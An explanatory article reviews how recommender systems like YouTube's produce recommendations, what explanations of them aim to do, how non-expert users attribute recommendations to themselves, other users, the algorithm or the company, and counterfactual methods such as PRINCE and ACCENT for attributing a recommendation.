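# Explaining recommendations to non-expert users: crediting the algorithm, the user, other people or the platform

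## What does a recommender explanation explain, and how can we tell whether it helped?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, songs or news stories, for a particular user. Many services show a short statement beside a recommended item to tell the user why it appears, which researchers call an explanation. Most people who read these explanations are non-expert users, meaning they have no training in computing, and they cannot inspect the software to check whether an explanation is accurate.

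Suppose someone who mostly watches tennis opens YouTube and finds a three-day-old recording of a jazz concert on the home page. Any of these sentences might appear under it:

- "Because you watched the Wimbledon highlights."
- "People who watch the same tennis videos as you also watch this."
- "Our ranking model predicts that you will watch most of this video."
- "We are showing more videos from the past week."

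Each sentence credits a different actor: the current user, other users, the algorithm, or the organisation that runs the service. This four-way division comes from a 2020 interview study. All four sentences could be true of the same concert, because producing a recommendation takes several steps and each actor contributes to at least one of them.

### How the concert reached the home page

A recommender system starts from signals, which are its records of what people do. YouTube's help page lists watch history, searches, subscriptions, likes, dislikes, "Not interested" clicks and satisfaction surveys among the main ones. YouTube's home page draws primarily on watch history, while its suggestions for what to play next depend mainly on the current video.

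Scoring billions of videos for every visit would take too long, so the system first retrieves a much smaller set of candidates. One way to find them is collaborative filtering, which recommends items from patterns in many users' behaviour. *Content-based Related Video Recommendations*, a Google Research abstract, describes the classic version, which counts how many people watched one video right after another and ignores what either video contains. YouTube describes the tennis viewer's case in a blog post. If people who like the same tennis videos also enjoy jazz, the system may recommend jazz to someone who has never watched any.

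Content-based filtering matches the subject, sound or images of a video to those of videos the person already liked, so it would probably never have offered jazz to a tennis fan. But it can recommend a video that nobody has watched yet, for which collaborative filtering has no viewing pattern to use.

A ranking model then scores the candidates and sorts them. The company decides what the score should predict. Most social platforms chose engagement, meaning any score that depends only on users' moment-to-moment actions. Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that they did so because they can record a click immediately, but can't measure how one post in one feed affects advertising revenue or a user's happiness next year. He notes that YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, then switched to expected watch time after clickbait thumbnails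 had spread. The company has since added surveys in which viewers rate videos from one to five stars, and a model that predicts how people who don't fill them in would answer.

Business rules can override the ranking. YouTube demotes "borderline" videos, such as those claiming the moon landing was faked, even when a few viewers enjoy them. Human evaluators judge the videos, and a classifier extends their judgements to the whole site. According to YouTube, the policy led to a 70% drop in US watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels that viewers did not subscribe to.

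Engineers have rebuilt this pipeline several times, and each rebuild changed what an explanation could name. *The YouTube video recommendation system*, published by YouTube's team in 2010, described an early design. According to a researcher's blog notes from that year's conference, *RecSys 2010* (2010), the system counted the users who viewed both of two videos within 24 hours, corrected for popularity, and worked outwards from a set of seed videos. Such a system records the seed, so a "because you watched" explanation can name it. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) described a successor with one deep neural network for retrieving candidates and another for ranking them.

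Language models have since come into use for retrieval. In *PLUM*, He, Heldt and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's Gemini to generate recommendations roughly as a chatbot generates words. Every video gets a Semantic ID, a short sequence of code tokens computed from its content, and training pushes videos that people often watch together towards similar IDs. The model takes in the user's history (roughly the latest 100 watches in the team's scaling study) along with other features, and produces the ID of a video that the user is likely to click on. These videos join the candidates from older methods, and ranking follows as before. Each ID now reflects both a video's content and other people's behaviour, so the distinction between content-based and collaborative filtering has more or less disappeared. A recommendation also need not have any one watched video as its seed.

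Business rules are now applied inside the model too. In *Vectorizing the Trie*, Su, Katsman and colleagues (2026) restricted the model to videos from the last seven days. At each step of generation, they blocked every token that led outside a list of about 20 million recent videos, from a corpus of between 100 million and 1 billion. When they tested this on a feed of short videos, views of videos up to a week old rose by 5.1%. "We are showing more videos from the past week" would be a fair description of that decision, and the rule would be part of the reason a viewer was shown the jazz concert this way.

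In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Gemini-based agents rewrite parts of YouTube's ranking model, including the reward, the formula for what the model learns to maximise. The agents keep changes that improve "north star" business metrics, while engineers supply the initial idea and review the results. This makes it hard to separate the algorithm's role from the organisation's. If the model ranks the concert highly, it does so using a target that people at the company chose, whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

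### Giving the cause, or making the item look sensible

Early medical expert systems applied explicit rules, so their designers could explain a diagnosis by printing the rules the program had used. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes, in *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems*, call this a white-box approach because the explanation comes from the process that produced the advice. This is much harder with modern recommenders, whose models consist of large sets of numerical weights with no obvious meaning.

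A black-box approach produces an explanation without drawing on how the model chose the item. A shop might find in its sales records that customers who bought one product often bought another, and show this beneath an item that a different method had picked. The statement would be true of the sales records, but it wouldn't be the reason the item was recommended.

A statement of that sort is a justification that makes the item look sensible. An explanation in the strict sense gives the actual cause, though everyday usage and much of the research apply the word to both. Fidelity is how closely a statement matches what caused the recommendation. Users cannot judge fidelity from the wording. "Because you watched the Wimbledon highlights" reads the same whether that clip determined the recommendation, was one of a hundred watches the model used, or played no part.

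Statements also differ in scope. In the University of Amsterdam dissertation *Is explanation the cure?*, Wang (2026) separates local, global and joint explanations. A local explanation accounts for one recommendation, for instance that a film stars the same actor as another film you watched. A global explanation describes how the system works, for instance that it recommends by the popularity of genres. A joint explanation does both. Scope doesn't depend on who is credited. The company could give a local explanation of its own role, "this concert is here because we are favouring new videos today", or a global one, "we favour new videos". Scope matters when testing people's understanding, because someone who has read only a local explanation may understand why the concert appeared without knowing what would happen if they cleared their watch history.

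### Seven things an explanation might be for

Whether an explanation helped depends on what its designer wanted it to do. Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff drew up the list of aims that most researchers use. The table follows the definitions in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) and in the chapter by Jannach and colleagues, with the jazz concert as the example.

| Aim | Meaning | Success in the case of the concert |
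|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Users see how the system works | The viewer learns that other tennis fans' viewing brought the concert up |
| Scrutability | Users can tell the system it is wrong | The viewer points out that a guest watched the Wimbledon clip |
| Trust | Users gain confidence in the system | The viewer is readier to rely on the next suggestion |
| Effectiveness | Users make good decisions | The viewer plays the concert only if they are going to like it |
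| Persuasiveness | Users try or buy the item | The viewer plays the concert |
| Efficiency | Users decide faster | The viewer decides at a glance |
| Satisfaction | Users find the service easier or more enjoyable | The viewer likes using the home page more |

Researchers have studied some of these purposes more than others. Ingrid Nunes and Dietmar Jannach reviewed more than 200 papers in *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) and found that transparency was the most common purpose, followed by effectiveness. Only seven of the papers concentrated on scrutability.

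The table also shows that two aims, effectiveness and persuasion, can conflict. If the viewer dislikes jazz, an effective explanation leads them to skip the concert and a persuasive one leads them to play it. Fatih Gedikli and colleagues measured this conflict in a laboratory study of film recommendations with 105 participants, which Jannach and colleagues recount in detail. Participants first rated some films so that the system could make recommendations. They then saw one of ten types of explanation, without any details of the film, and rated how likely they were to want to watch the film. Later they rated the same films again, in a different order and with full details and a trailer, without knowing that they were the same films. If the two ratings agree, the explanation gave people an accurate idea of the film. If the rating from the explanation alone is higher, the explanation oversold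 the film.

Simple counts of how many other users had given the film four stars or more oversold films the most. Tag clouds, which display a film's features as a cluster of words, were among the most effective, with a gap close to zero, but participants needed significantly longer to decide with them. A company that cared about whether people liked what they chose would pick the tag clouds, but it might well pick the counts if it judged these designs by clicks.

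*Knowledge-aware Autoencoders for Explainable Recommender Sytems* (2018) contains formulas for both quantities. Write $r_{ui}$ for user $u$'s rating of item $i$ before seeing the explanation, $r^e_{ui}$ for the rating after seeing it, and $r^t_{ui}$ for a further rating that stands in for what the item is really worth to the user. With a set $U$ of users and $N$ recommended items each:

$$\text{persuasiveness} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left(r^e_{ui}-r_{ui}\right) \qquad \text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left|r^e_{ui}-r^t_{ui}\right|$$

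Despite its name, the effectiveness figure measures error, so lower is better. Its absolute value keeps overselling one item from cancelling underselling another, but some studies average the plain difference instead. In *Concentrating on the Impact* (2023), users of one style of explanation overrated items by 0.2 points in one product domain and underrated them by 0.3 in the other. The pooled figure was −0.1, close to the ideal of zero even though users misjudged items in both domains. The evidence for Gedikli's tag clouds is stronger because the two sets of ratings also correlated strongly.

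### Measuring understanding

Perceived understanding is how well users say they understand the system. Objective understanding is how well they answer factual questions about it or predict what it will do. Wang found that most earlier studies measured only one of the two. Questionnaires are easy to run, and many use the label "transparency" for perceived understanding. For example, participants in the 2018 autoencoder study answered a transparency item about whether they had understood the reason for the order of two films. A "yes" shows that they felt they understood, but nobody checked whether the reason they had in mind was correct.

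Users' sense of how well they understand a recommendation can easily differ from how well they actually understand it. The tennis viewer reads "because you watched the Wimbledon highlights", finds it perfectly clear, and concludes that deleting the clip from their history will stop the jazz recommendation. But if the concert was recommended because of the viewing habits of thousands of other tennis fans, and the viewer's history holds a hundred more tennis videos, the jazz may well still be recommended. The viewer would then feel they understood the system better, yet have predicted its behavior wrongly. Conversely, a person who learns about candidates, ranking and business rules might answer more questions correctly but feel less sure of understanding the system than before, because they have discovered how much there is to understand.

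Wang notes from earlier experiments that users often overlook explanations and that some misremember having seen them, which can make either measure unreliable. A null result may therefore mean that the explanation taught people nothing, or only that they never read it.

### Measuring trust

Researchers usually define trust as users' perceived confidence in the system and measure it by questionnaire, according to *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems* (2024). Typically, users say whether they agree with a statement such as "The explanation increased my trust in the system," which comes from the 2018 autoencoder study. Researchers can instead measure loyalty, meaning whether people come back, but this requires a long experiment. In some of the work that Nunes and Jannach reviewed, researchers expected trust to follow from transparency and did not make it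 the direct purpose of the explanation.

An explanation that makes a system more transparent can lower trust if it reveals something users dislike, as *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* acknowledges. A viewer who learns that a company's commercial aims helped put the concert on the home page might trust the page less, and that loss of trust might be justified.

Calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's reliability, is a better measure of success than increased trust. In a hypothetical experiment, people who see no explanations rate their trust in a good recommender at 5 out of 7 and in a poor one at 3, while people who see explanations rate both at 6. Average trust is two points higher with explanations, but people no longer distinguish the good recommender from the poor one. A study that tested only one recommender and asked only whether trust increased would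 count this as a success. To detect the problem, researchers need to vary the quality of the recommendations or check whether people follow good suggestions and reject bad ones.

Calibrating trust also requires deciding what the system should be reliable at. YouTube counts watch time as "valued" only when viewers give the video four or five stars, because people sometimes regret what they watched. A recommender could predict viewing time almost perfectly and still recommend videos that people regret watching. Someone who relied on it to find worthwhile videos would be trusting it too much, even though its predictions were accurate.

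## Whom do non-experts already hold responsible for what they are shown?

Before reading any explanation, the tennis viewer probably has some idea of why the jazz concert is on the home page. They might think it is there because they once searched for a saxophone teacher, or suspect that the festival paid for the spot. Researchers call this kind of informal causal account a folk theory, and people interpret an explanation in light of the theory they already hold.

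The division into four actors comes from interviews about such theories. In *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube*, Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues (2020) asked people with no computing background what they thought influenced their recommendations. Earlier researchers had mostly asked Facebook and Twitter users, or people who make videos for a living.

### Eighteen interviews about YouTube

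Between January and May 2019, the researchers interviewed 18 people, six each in Belgium, Costa Rica and Germany. They were 37 to 60 years old, so they had grown up without recommender systems. All of them watched YouTube at least once a week, and none had a channel. The researchers looked for people with a university degree and excluded anyone who had studied or worked in computing.

Each interview had three phases. Participants first filled in a questionnaire, which asked among other things whether they knew that YouTube recommends videos. Anyone who said yes had to point to the recommendations on the screen. They then drew a concept map, a diagram of ideas joined by lines, showing everything they thought affected their recommendations. The interviewer waited until they had run out of ideas, then suggested five more: channel subscriptions, location, likes, sharing and comments. The researchers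 took all five from published accounts of how YouTube works.

The researchers identified 16 influence factors in the transcripts and sorted them into four groups of beliefs, one for each actor. The table separates the factors that match one of the interviewer's five suggestions from those that don't.

| Actor | Group of beliefs | Factors the interviewer did not suggest | Factors matching a suggestion |
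|---|---|---|---|
| Current user | Previous actions | Own watch history, own searches | Own subscriptions, likes and dislikes, comments, shared videos |
| Other users | Social media | How much other people watch a video | Other people's likes and dislikes, other people's comments |
| Algorithm | Recommender system | Which users are similar, which videos are similar, when the person watches | Where the person watches |
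| Organisation | Company policy | Paid placement, data sharing between companies, psychologists on the staff | None |

According to Alvarado and colleagues, participants mentioned watch history, searches and both sorts of similarity without prompting. They did not bring up subscriptions, likes or comments themselves, but readily agreed that these mattered once the interviewer mentioned them. This is a little surprising, since YouTube invites people to use these controls to express an opinion. But many participants said that they rarely or never clicked "like", and at least five watched a lot of YouTube without an account.

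Agreement with a suggestion is weak evidence that someone already believed it because, as the researchers point out, recognising an idea is easier than recalling it. All five suggestions were also real or likely signals, so the interviews don't show how many people would have agreed to an invented one. But participants didn't agree to everything, since two rejected the idea that location matters.

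Nobody mentioned the time a viewer spends on a video, even though YouTube had switched to ranking by expected watch time seven years earlier. Nobody mentioned titles, descriptions, thumbnails, demographics, or co-watching (how often the same people watch two given videos) either. Most of these signals leave no trace that viewers can see. Viewers can see a search box and a list of what they have watched, but no count of the minutes YouTube has recorded.

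### Aware of the system, vague about how it works

Sixteen of the 18 participants knew about the recommendations before the interview, and the other two recognised them once the researchers pointed them out. Thirteen used them actively. Participants could often say what influenced a recommendation, but not how. For example, several thought that YouTube looks for people with similar tastes, but none could say what would make two users similar.

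Their accounts of subscriptions show how much this leaves them to guess. Two participants believed that subscribing to a channel brings more videos on the same topic. Another thought it brings more videos from that channel only, and a fourth thought that the channel's number of subscribers is what matters. One man estimated that 60% of his recommendations came from his subscriptions. All of them believed that subscriptions matter, but they would predict different results from subscribing.

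The researchers inferred this shallow understanding from what people could explain. They did not test people on right and wrong answers, which would have been hard because they had no access to YouTube's system and could compare beliefs only with published descriptions of it. In surveys of perceived understanding, people only have to say whether they understand. In an older survey of US adults, reported in the Benton Institute's *Many Facebook users don't understand how the site's news feed works*, 53% of Facebook users said they did not understand why the feed included some posts and not others. Some of the rest might well have struggled to explain it to an interviewer.

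### The company, and how people felt about it

Participants also talked about the company, although none of the interviewer's five suggestions concerned it. Three thought that people could pay for a position among the recommendations. Others believed that Google, Facebook and other firms shared data with one another, and two said that YouTube employed psychologists to keep viewers watching. Alvarado and colleagues attribute at least one of these beliefs to nine of their 18 participants.

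The researchers report strong negative emotions about paid placement and about psychologists working to maximise profit. One man said of paid placement, "I think it has to do with money and that is a pity". Another participant felt "sad about the world" at the thought of a whole team of such psychologists. The researchers quote only these two people's feelings, so the interviews show that such reactions exist but give little indication of how common they are.

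One participant also blamed other users for what YouTube showed her. She complained that popular songs she disliked kept appearing because so many other people played them, and she expected videos of animal cruelty to reach her in the same way. She thought YouTube was wrong to assume that she shared other users' tastes.

### From groups of beliefs to a design idea

The researchers suggested that explanations could show whether the algorithm, the user's actions, other users' actions or the company running the platform "is responsible for the presented recommendations". They did not build such an explanation or show one to anyone. They also proposed letting users reduce the influence of other people's viewing, and asked companies to be open about paid positions and data sharing. They suggested that others study whether such openness would increase trust.

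The four actors are the researchers' own categories, and some of the borders between them are debatable. The researchers counted the belief that YouTube recommends what many people watch under "other users", but the belief that it recommends what similar people watch under "algorithm", because the software has to calculate the similarity. A designer would surely say that "People who watch the same tennis videos as you also watch this" credits other users. The researchers also filed the time and place of viewing under the algorithm, though these are facts about the current user. They filed data from other companies under the organisation, though much of that data records what the user did elsewhere.

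Participants' wording often doesn't make clear who they had in mind. One said that "they look for people that are similar to you", where "they" could mean the engineers, the company or the software. Another imagined YouTube as a "he" who offers more videos after a like. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) summarises another 2020 study, in which Spotify users described the recommender either as a social being that keeps them under surveillance or as a machine that they can train. Many people do not make the distinction between "our algorithm" and "our company" that a label might rely on.

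The study also cannot show how common a belief is, because its participants were eighteen educated volunteers, two-thirds of them between 37 and 43. They all talked about one platform in 2019, before YouTube started using language models to find candidate videos. The researchers found no differences by country, but with six people from each they could have detected only very large ones. Many participants also shared their account with someone else, often a young child, which makes it unclear whose viewing a belief about "my" watch history refers to. An explanation that begins "because you watched" would be unclear in the same way.

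### Facebook users who blamed themselves or their friends

In studies from a few years earlier, some Facebook users did not credit an algorithm for what they saw. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, recruited to roughly match the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and income. They asked participants whether a public story posted by an imaginary friend would appear in their own feed. Twenty-five said that it certainly would. They believed that Facebook displayed everything their friends posted, and that if they missed something, they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

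The researchers then showed each participant FeedVis, a tool they had built that set every post by the person's friends beside the posts that Facebook had put in the feed. Some discovered that they had attributed missing posts to their friends rather than to the algorithm, and that this mistake had affected how they saw their friendships. Seven had assumed that certain friends didn't post, and one thought that a friend with family problems had closed her account. Another had taken a friend's apparent silence as a sign of distance: "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person".

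Emilee Rader and Rebecca Gray asked Facebook users in a 2015 survey whether their feed showed them every post by their friends. They identified six beliefs, which Alvarado and colleagues list. One is that the feed shows every post. Another, called producer privacy, is that posts are missing because friends chose not to share them with everybody. The other four concern posts the feed does not show, preferences it does not reflect, unexpected patterns, and guesses about an algorithm that filters posts. None of the six is about the company's commercial decisions.

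In the Facebook study, 15 of 40 people knew about the algorithm, compared with 16 of 18 in the later YouTube study. Years of press coverage may have raised awareness, but the YouTube test was also easier. YouTube labels its recommendations as recommendations, so participants only had to know that a visible feature existed. The Facebook users had to realise that posts were missing from a feed that did not mention any selection. Most of those who did had worked it out for themselves, typically by noticing that they saw some friends far more than others. All seven who managed a Facebook page or group knew, because Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached.

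The interviews also produced ten folk theories about how Facebook selects posts, which Eslami and colleagues published separately in 2016 as *First I "like" it, then I hide it*. Quartz's *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious* sets out all ten, and most of them credit an actor from the later YouTube study:

- The reader's own behaviour is the cause in the "personal engagement" theory, where interacting with a friend brings more of that friend's posts, and in the "control panel" theory, where hiding a post keeps similar ones away.
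- Other people are the cause in the "global popularity" theory, and in the theory of "loud and quiet friends", where people who post constantly crowd out the rest.
- Several theories describe rules of selection, for example that plain text reaches more people than photos, that new friends get a boost, or that Facebook picks posts at random.
- In the "Eye of Providence" theory, Facebook is an all-seeing power whose workings nobody can know.

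People who hold that last theory come closest to crediting the organisation. But the theory is about what Facebook can see, with no mention of advertisers or profit, and it could equally describe an algorithm that detects a great deal.

### Does the company come up unasked?

In later interviews, people mostly name the same four actors, though they often mention the company partly because of the questions they are asked. Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues (2021), in *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?*, interviewed 40 people aged 19 to 45 about services such as Amazon, YouTube, Netflix and Spotify. Most said that the systems recommended items similar to what they had already watched, browsed or bought, and some mentioned the preferences of similar users. Several also talked about the company. One said of the recommendations, "it's just for their benefit".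 Another reasoned that Netflix wants people to enjoy what they watch because it depends on subscriptions, while a service that depends on advertising may show them things that grab their attention but do them no good.

That is a shrewder account of business incentives than anything Alvarado and colleagues quote. However, the interviewers had asked directly about the system's goals and motivations, so it is weak evidence of what people would have raised on their own. The participants also came from Reddit and included an engineer and a business analyst, so not all of them were non-experts.

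*When corporate dataveillance brings beneficial experiences* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2025) reports interviews with ten French-speaking YouTube users in Quebec, aged 18 to 29, in early 2023. They talked a lot about the company and were fairly relaxed about it. They named their watch history, searches, likes, comments, subscriptions, location and data from other Google services. They also named viewing time, which none of the 18 people in the 2019 interviews had mentioned. One woman pointed out that YouTube records whether you watched the whole video. With samples this small, the difference could come from age, the four years between the interviews, or chance.

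Several of the Quebec participants described a trade in which they hand over data and get a free service. One of them, whom the researchers call Thomas, considered it a good deal because YouTube gave him entertainment and things to learn. Eight years earlier, one of Eslami's participants had felt like a mouse in an experiment and accepted that as "the price I pay to be part of this free thing". In the Quebec study, too, the interviewers' questions led participants to talk about the company. The prepared questions avoided the words "algorithm", "data" and "surveillance", but they did ask how YouTube might have information about the participant and what it did with it.

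Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Falling behind again?*, interviewed 21 older adults and had them map out how video recommendations work. Almost all were aware of algorithms to some extent. *When YouTube Meets Grandma* (2025), the same researchers' summary of this study and a related one with people aged 60 to 75, describes two ways participants explained recommendations. Some thought that YouTube compares videos and offers more of the same. Others thought that it studies the viewer and guesses their tastes from age, gender or home town. Neither explanation involves other people's behaviour, so the second, which Zhang and Liu call "user-based", is not collaborative filtering.

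These older adults did refer to the company in their analogies. Some compared YouTube to a free newspaper in which advertisements pay for the stories, and others to television, where the commercials suit whoever is likely to be watching. They knew how the service makes money, but this doesn't show whether they thought that money affects which videos YouTube recommends, since a newspaper can run advertisements without letting advertisers choose its front page. They also applied ideas about other apps to YouTube. People who suspected Facebook of listening to their conversations about refrigerators easily assumed that YouTube did so too.

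Across these studies, people regularly credit their own actions and the workings of the system. They also mention other users often, though less consistently. The best evidence that non-experts think of the organisation without prompting comes from the 2019 interviews, in which half the participants brought it up although it was not on the interviewer's list. To find out how typical this is, someone would need to ask a large, representative sample an open question about why a particular video appeared, and count the answers.

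### When an explanation meets a belief

An explanation such as "Because you watched the Wimbledon highlights" fits the belief that interviewees volunteer most easily, so people will probably accept it without much thought. It may strengthen their impression that nothing else affects what they see. In the 2016 Facebook study, researchers asked participants how they would change what appeared in their feed. According to Quartz, the participants drew on only two of the ten theories, personal engagement and the control panel, both of which concern the user's own actions. Eight of the 40 could not think of any way to change it. People seem to act on the causes they can control, even when they know of others.

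A folk theory can be useful even if it is inaccurate. Quartz cites a 1986 study of home thermostats, in which some people thought a thermostat worked like a valve, letting in more heat the further they turned it. A thermostat actually just switches the heating on and off to hold a set temperature, yet in some cases the people who believed the valve theory used less energy. Similarly, a viewer who thinks the system simply counts topics may manage their recommendations well enough by clicking on what they like.

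Users' beliefs about an algorithm can also lead them to act in ways that seem to confirm those beliefs. Rader and Gray described a loop in which beliefs change what users do, their behaviour changes the data the algorithm receives, and the resulting feed shapes their beliefs. Thomas may be an example. When he wants to learn something new, he searches for it on YouTube, or jokingly tells his phone that he would like to learn to snowboard. He says that talking to the phone usually works. But if he also searches for snowboarding, or lingers on the first snowboarding video he sees, he would get the recommendations even if nothing was listening. A vague explanation such as "based on your activity" would give him no reason to doubt that his phone listens.

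An explanation can also correct a mistaken belief, as FeedVis did when it showed people that Facebook, not their friends, had kept posts from them. Nineteen of the 40 participants were dissatisfied or angry at first, but more than half came to appreciate the filtering once they saw how much of the hidden material did not interest them. Of the 30 who answered a follow-up email two to six months later, 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and most had changed how they used Facebook, such as by adjusting their settings or being more careful with likes. Six were less satisfied, and one had stopped using the site because "I felt like I was being lied to". The ten who never replied may have been less happy than the rest. Participants had also spent one to three hours in a laboratory looking at their friends' missing posts, so a line of text under a video is unlikely to change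 minds as thoroughly.

The hardest case is an explanation that contradicts what the viewer already believes. Suppose the viewer is convinced that the festival paid for the concert to be recommended, and reads that it appeared "because you watched the Wimbledon highlights". They may drop the suspicion, or they may decide that YouTube is hiding the real reason. Naming the company might not help either, because people suspect it of different decisions from the ones it describes. For instance, YouTube explains that it takes a channel's reputation into account, but that is not among the 16 factors from the 2019 interviews, where participants talked about bought places and psychologists. "We are showing more videos from the past week" could be true and still leave this viewer wondering who had paid.

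## How can a system work out which actor brought about a recommendation?

To check whether the festival had paid, as the tennis viewer suspected, someone at YouTube would have to find out why the concert appeared on the home page. Engineers there can inspect the code, the viewer's history and other users' histories, but they would still have to define what it means for an actor to bring about a recommendation. Researchers have built several methods based on different definitions.

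### One calculation, two true sentences

Even item-to-item collaborative filtering, the older method that counts how many people watched both of two videos, makes it hard to say whom to credit. In *Post-hoc Explanations for Complex Model Recommendations using Simple Methods*, Shmaryahu, Shani and Shapira (2020) measure the similarity of two films by dividing the number of people who watched both by the number who watched at least one. Suppose 1,000 people watched the Wimbledon highlights, 400 watched the jazz concert and 280 watched both. Then 1,120 people watched at least one, and the similarity is 280/1,120, or 0.25. If no other unwatched video scores higher, the program recommends the concert.

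"Because you watched the Wimbledon highlights" and "People who watched the Wimbledon highlights also watched this" both describe this calculation. The first mentions the video that the program looked up, and the second mentions what it found there. Shmaryahu and colleagues put both into one explanation, which tells people that they watched a certain film *m* and that "many people who like m also like this movie". Without changing the program, a designer could credit the user by keeping only the first half of that explanation, or other people by keeping only the second.

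The concert recommendation also depended on both the viewer and other users. If the viewer had never watched the highlights, the program would not have looked them up, and if nobody had watched both videos, the similarity would have been zero. But the other users' contribution was spread across 280 people, so if one of them had skipped the concert, the similarity would have fallen only to 0.249. A method that looks for individual actions that made a difference will therefore tend to pick out the viewer's, even though the other users' actions together mattered just as much.

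Privacy can be a reason to leave out part of an explanation. Ghazimatin (2021), in *Enhancing Explainability and Scrutability of Recommender Systems*, describes a reader who is recommended a book about recovering from addiction because she follows Alice, who follows the topic of addiction. To protect Alice, Ghazimatin suggests shortening the explanation to "because you follow Alice". This is true, but it credits the reader's action and leaves out Alice's interest in the topic, which the recommendation also depended on.

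### Reading the reason off a simple model

With the item-to-item program, an engineer can take an explanation directly from the calculation. The program compares the concert with each video in the viewer's history, keeps the highest similarity as the score, and inserts the title of the most similar video into a sentence. The explanation is fully faithful to the calculation because the video it names is certain to be the one that produced the score.

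This guarantee holds only if the simple program chose the item and no later step changed the result. It also weakens if the program adds up similarities across the whole history, because the highlights might then contribute more than any other video and still account for only a tenth of the score.

Most modern models do not produce a readable record of how they reached a recommendation. Matrix factorisation, for example, computes a film's score by multiplying two lists of learned numbers, one for the user and one for the film.

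Some neural recommenders calculate an "attention weight" for each item in a person's history. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders*, Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2021) used film ratings to test whether these weights explain recommendations, and found them a poor guide to which films mattered. They removed the films with the highest weights until they expected a different recommendation to come first, then retrained the model to check. They had to remove nine films on average, and the expected replacement appeared in 73% of cases. Their own method, ACCENT, removed about three films and succeeded in 82% of cases.

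### Finding the smallest change that alters the recommendation

ACCENT builds on an earlier method, PRINCE. Both produce counterfactual explanations, which are sets of the user's actions without which a different item would have ranked first. *PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) defines the best explanation as the smallest such set. For example, an explanation might read, "If you had not watched these two tennis videos, a cookery video would have appeared instead of the concert."

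PRINCE works on recommenders that use personalised PageRank. These represent a shop or website as a network in which users, items, categories and reviews are points, and actions such as rating or reviewing are links. Imagine a surfer who starts at the user and keeps following links at random, but at each step has a 15% chance of jumping back to the user. The recommender ranks items by how often the surfer lands on them, and recommends the highest-ranked one the user has not yet tried. In symbols, with $W$ for the probabilities of stepping from one point to another, $e_u$ for a vector that marks the user $u$, and $\alpha = 0.15$:

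$$\text{PPR}(u,\cdot) = \alpha\, e_u + (1-\alpha)\,\text{PPR}(u,\cdot)\,W$$

Checking every possible set of deletions would take far too long, because a user with 50 actions has about a quadrillion sets. PRINCE gets around this as follows:

1. It deletes all of the user's actions $A$ from the network. From each item $n$ that the user had acted on, it then calculates how often the surfer would reach the recommended item $r$ and how often a rival $r^*$.
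2. It turns the difference into a contribution for each action: $W(u,n)\,[\text{PPR}(n,r \mid A) - \text{PPR}(n,r^* \mid A)]$. A positive number means that the action favours the recommended item over the rival.
3. It removes actions one at a time, largest contribution first, until the contributions of the remaining actions add up to less than zero. At that point the rival has overtaken.
4. It repeats this for each rival and keeps the smallest set.

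The contributions don't have to be recalculated after each removal, because the surfer's steps before it last leaves the user affect both items equally and cancel out of the comparison, while its later steps are in parts of the network that the user's actions don't touch. In a small example from the paper, a user has two actions with contributions of 0.095 and −0.022. The total is positive, so the recommended item leads. Removing the first action leaves only the second, which favours the rival, so the total becomes −0.022 and the rival wins.

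Ghazimatin and colleagues prove that this procedure finds a smallest set of actions whose removal changes the recommendation, whenever such a set exists. For this family of recommenders, PRINCE therefore guarantees that the recommendation would have been different without the named actions. This is a strong result, but it leaves several questions open.

The explanation depends on which items are allowed to replace the recommended one. On Amazon data, the average explanation contained 5.1 actions when the replacement had to come from the original top three and 1.8 when it could come from the top twenty, even though the users' histories and the recommender were the same. There may also be several equally small sets of actions that explain a recommendation, and the user sees only one of them.

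The larger limitation is that PRINCE only removes the user's own actions, so it can't credit anyone else. The researchers chose this because users can't change what other people do, and because of privacy. When they asked 500 crowd workers how they felt about being exposed to others through explanations, about 75% either disapproved or wanted to be anonymous. But the surfer reaches most items through other people's ratings and reviews. In one case, PRINCE explained a recommendation for a baby stroller by the customer's high rating of a storage basket for baby things. A rival method, which looks for a strong path through the network, explained the same recommendation by another shopper who had liked both the stroller and a hair paste the customer used. PRINCE shows that the basket rating was necessary, but not that it mattered more than other shoppers' behaviour, because PRINCE never tries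 removing their actions.

### When no single video decides

PRINCE's proof does not apply to neural networks. Finding out what a network would have recommended without a certain film requires retraining it, and doing this for every possible deletion would take too long. ACCENT therefore uses an influence function, a formula that estimates how a trained network's scores would shift without one of its training examples. It adds up these estimates, largest first, until the total should be enough to close the gap in score between the recommended film and a rival.

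Because these are estimates, Tran and colleagues checked them by retraining two networks without the named films. The predicted replacement came first in about 82% of cases with one network and 57% with the other. For the second network, more than two in five explanations of the form "without these films, you would have seen that one" were therefore wrong.

Removing an item can mean deleting it from the data on which the model trains or from the input to an already trained model. *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* (2022) uses the first definition, as do Tran and colleagues. A viewer who deletes a clip from their history today changes the input. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this second kind of removal in *From Top-1 to Top-K*, comparing eleven explainers while keeping each recommender fixed. They counted a removal as successful only if the recommended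 item left the top three (or, in other tests, the top five), which is harder to achieve than moving it out of first place.

In a test on film ratings with a matrix-factorisation recommender, ACCENT named one film on average and succeeded 18% of the time. PRINCE succeeded 14% of the time, though its proof doesn't cover this type of recommender. LXR, which learns in advance which parts of a history matter, succeeded 81% of the time but needed to name 11 films. The ranking of explainers also changed with the recommender. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on shopping data, LXR did well with two recommenders, but another method clearly beat it with a third.

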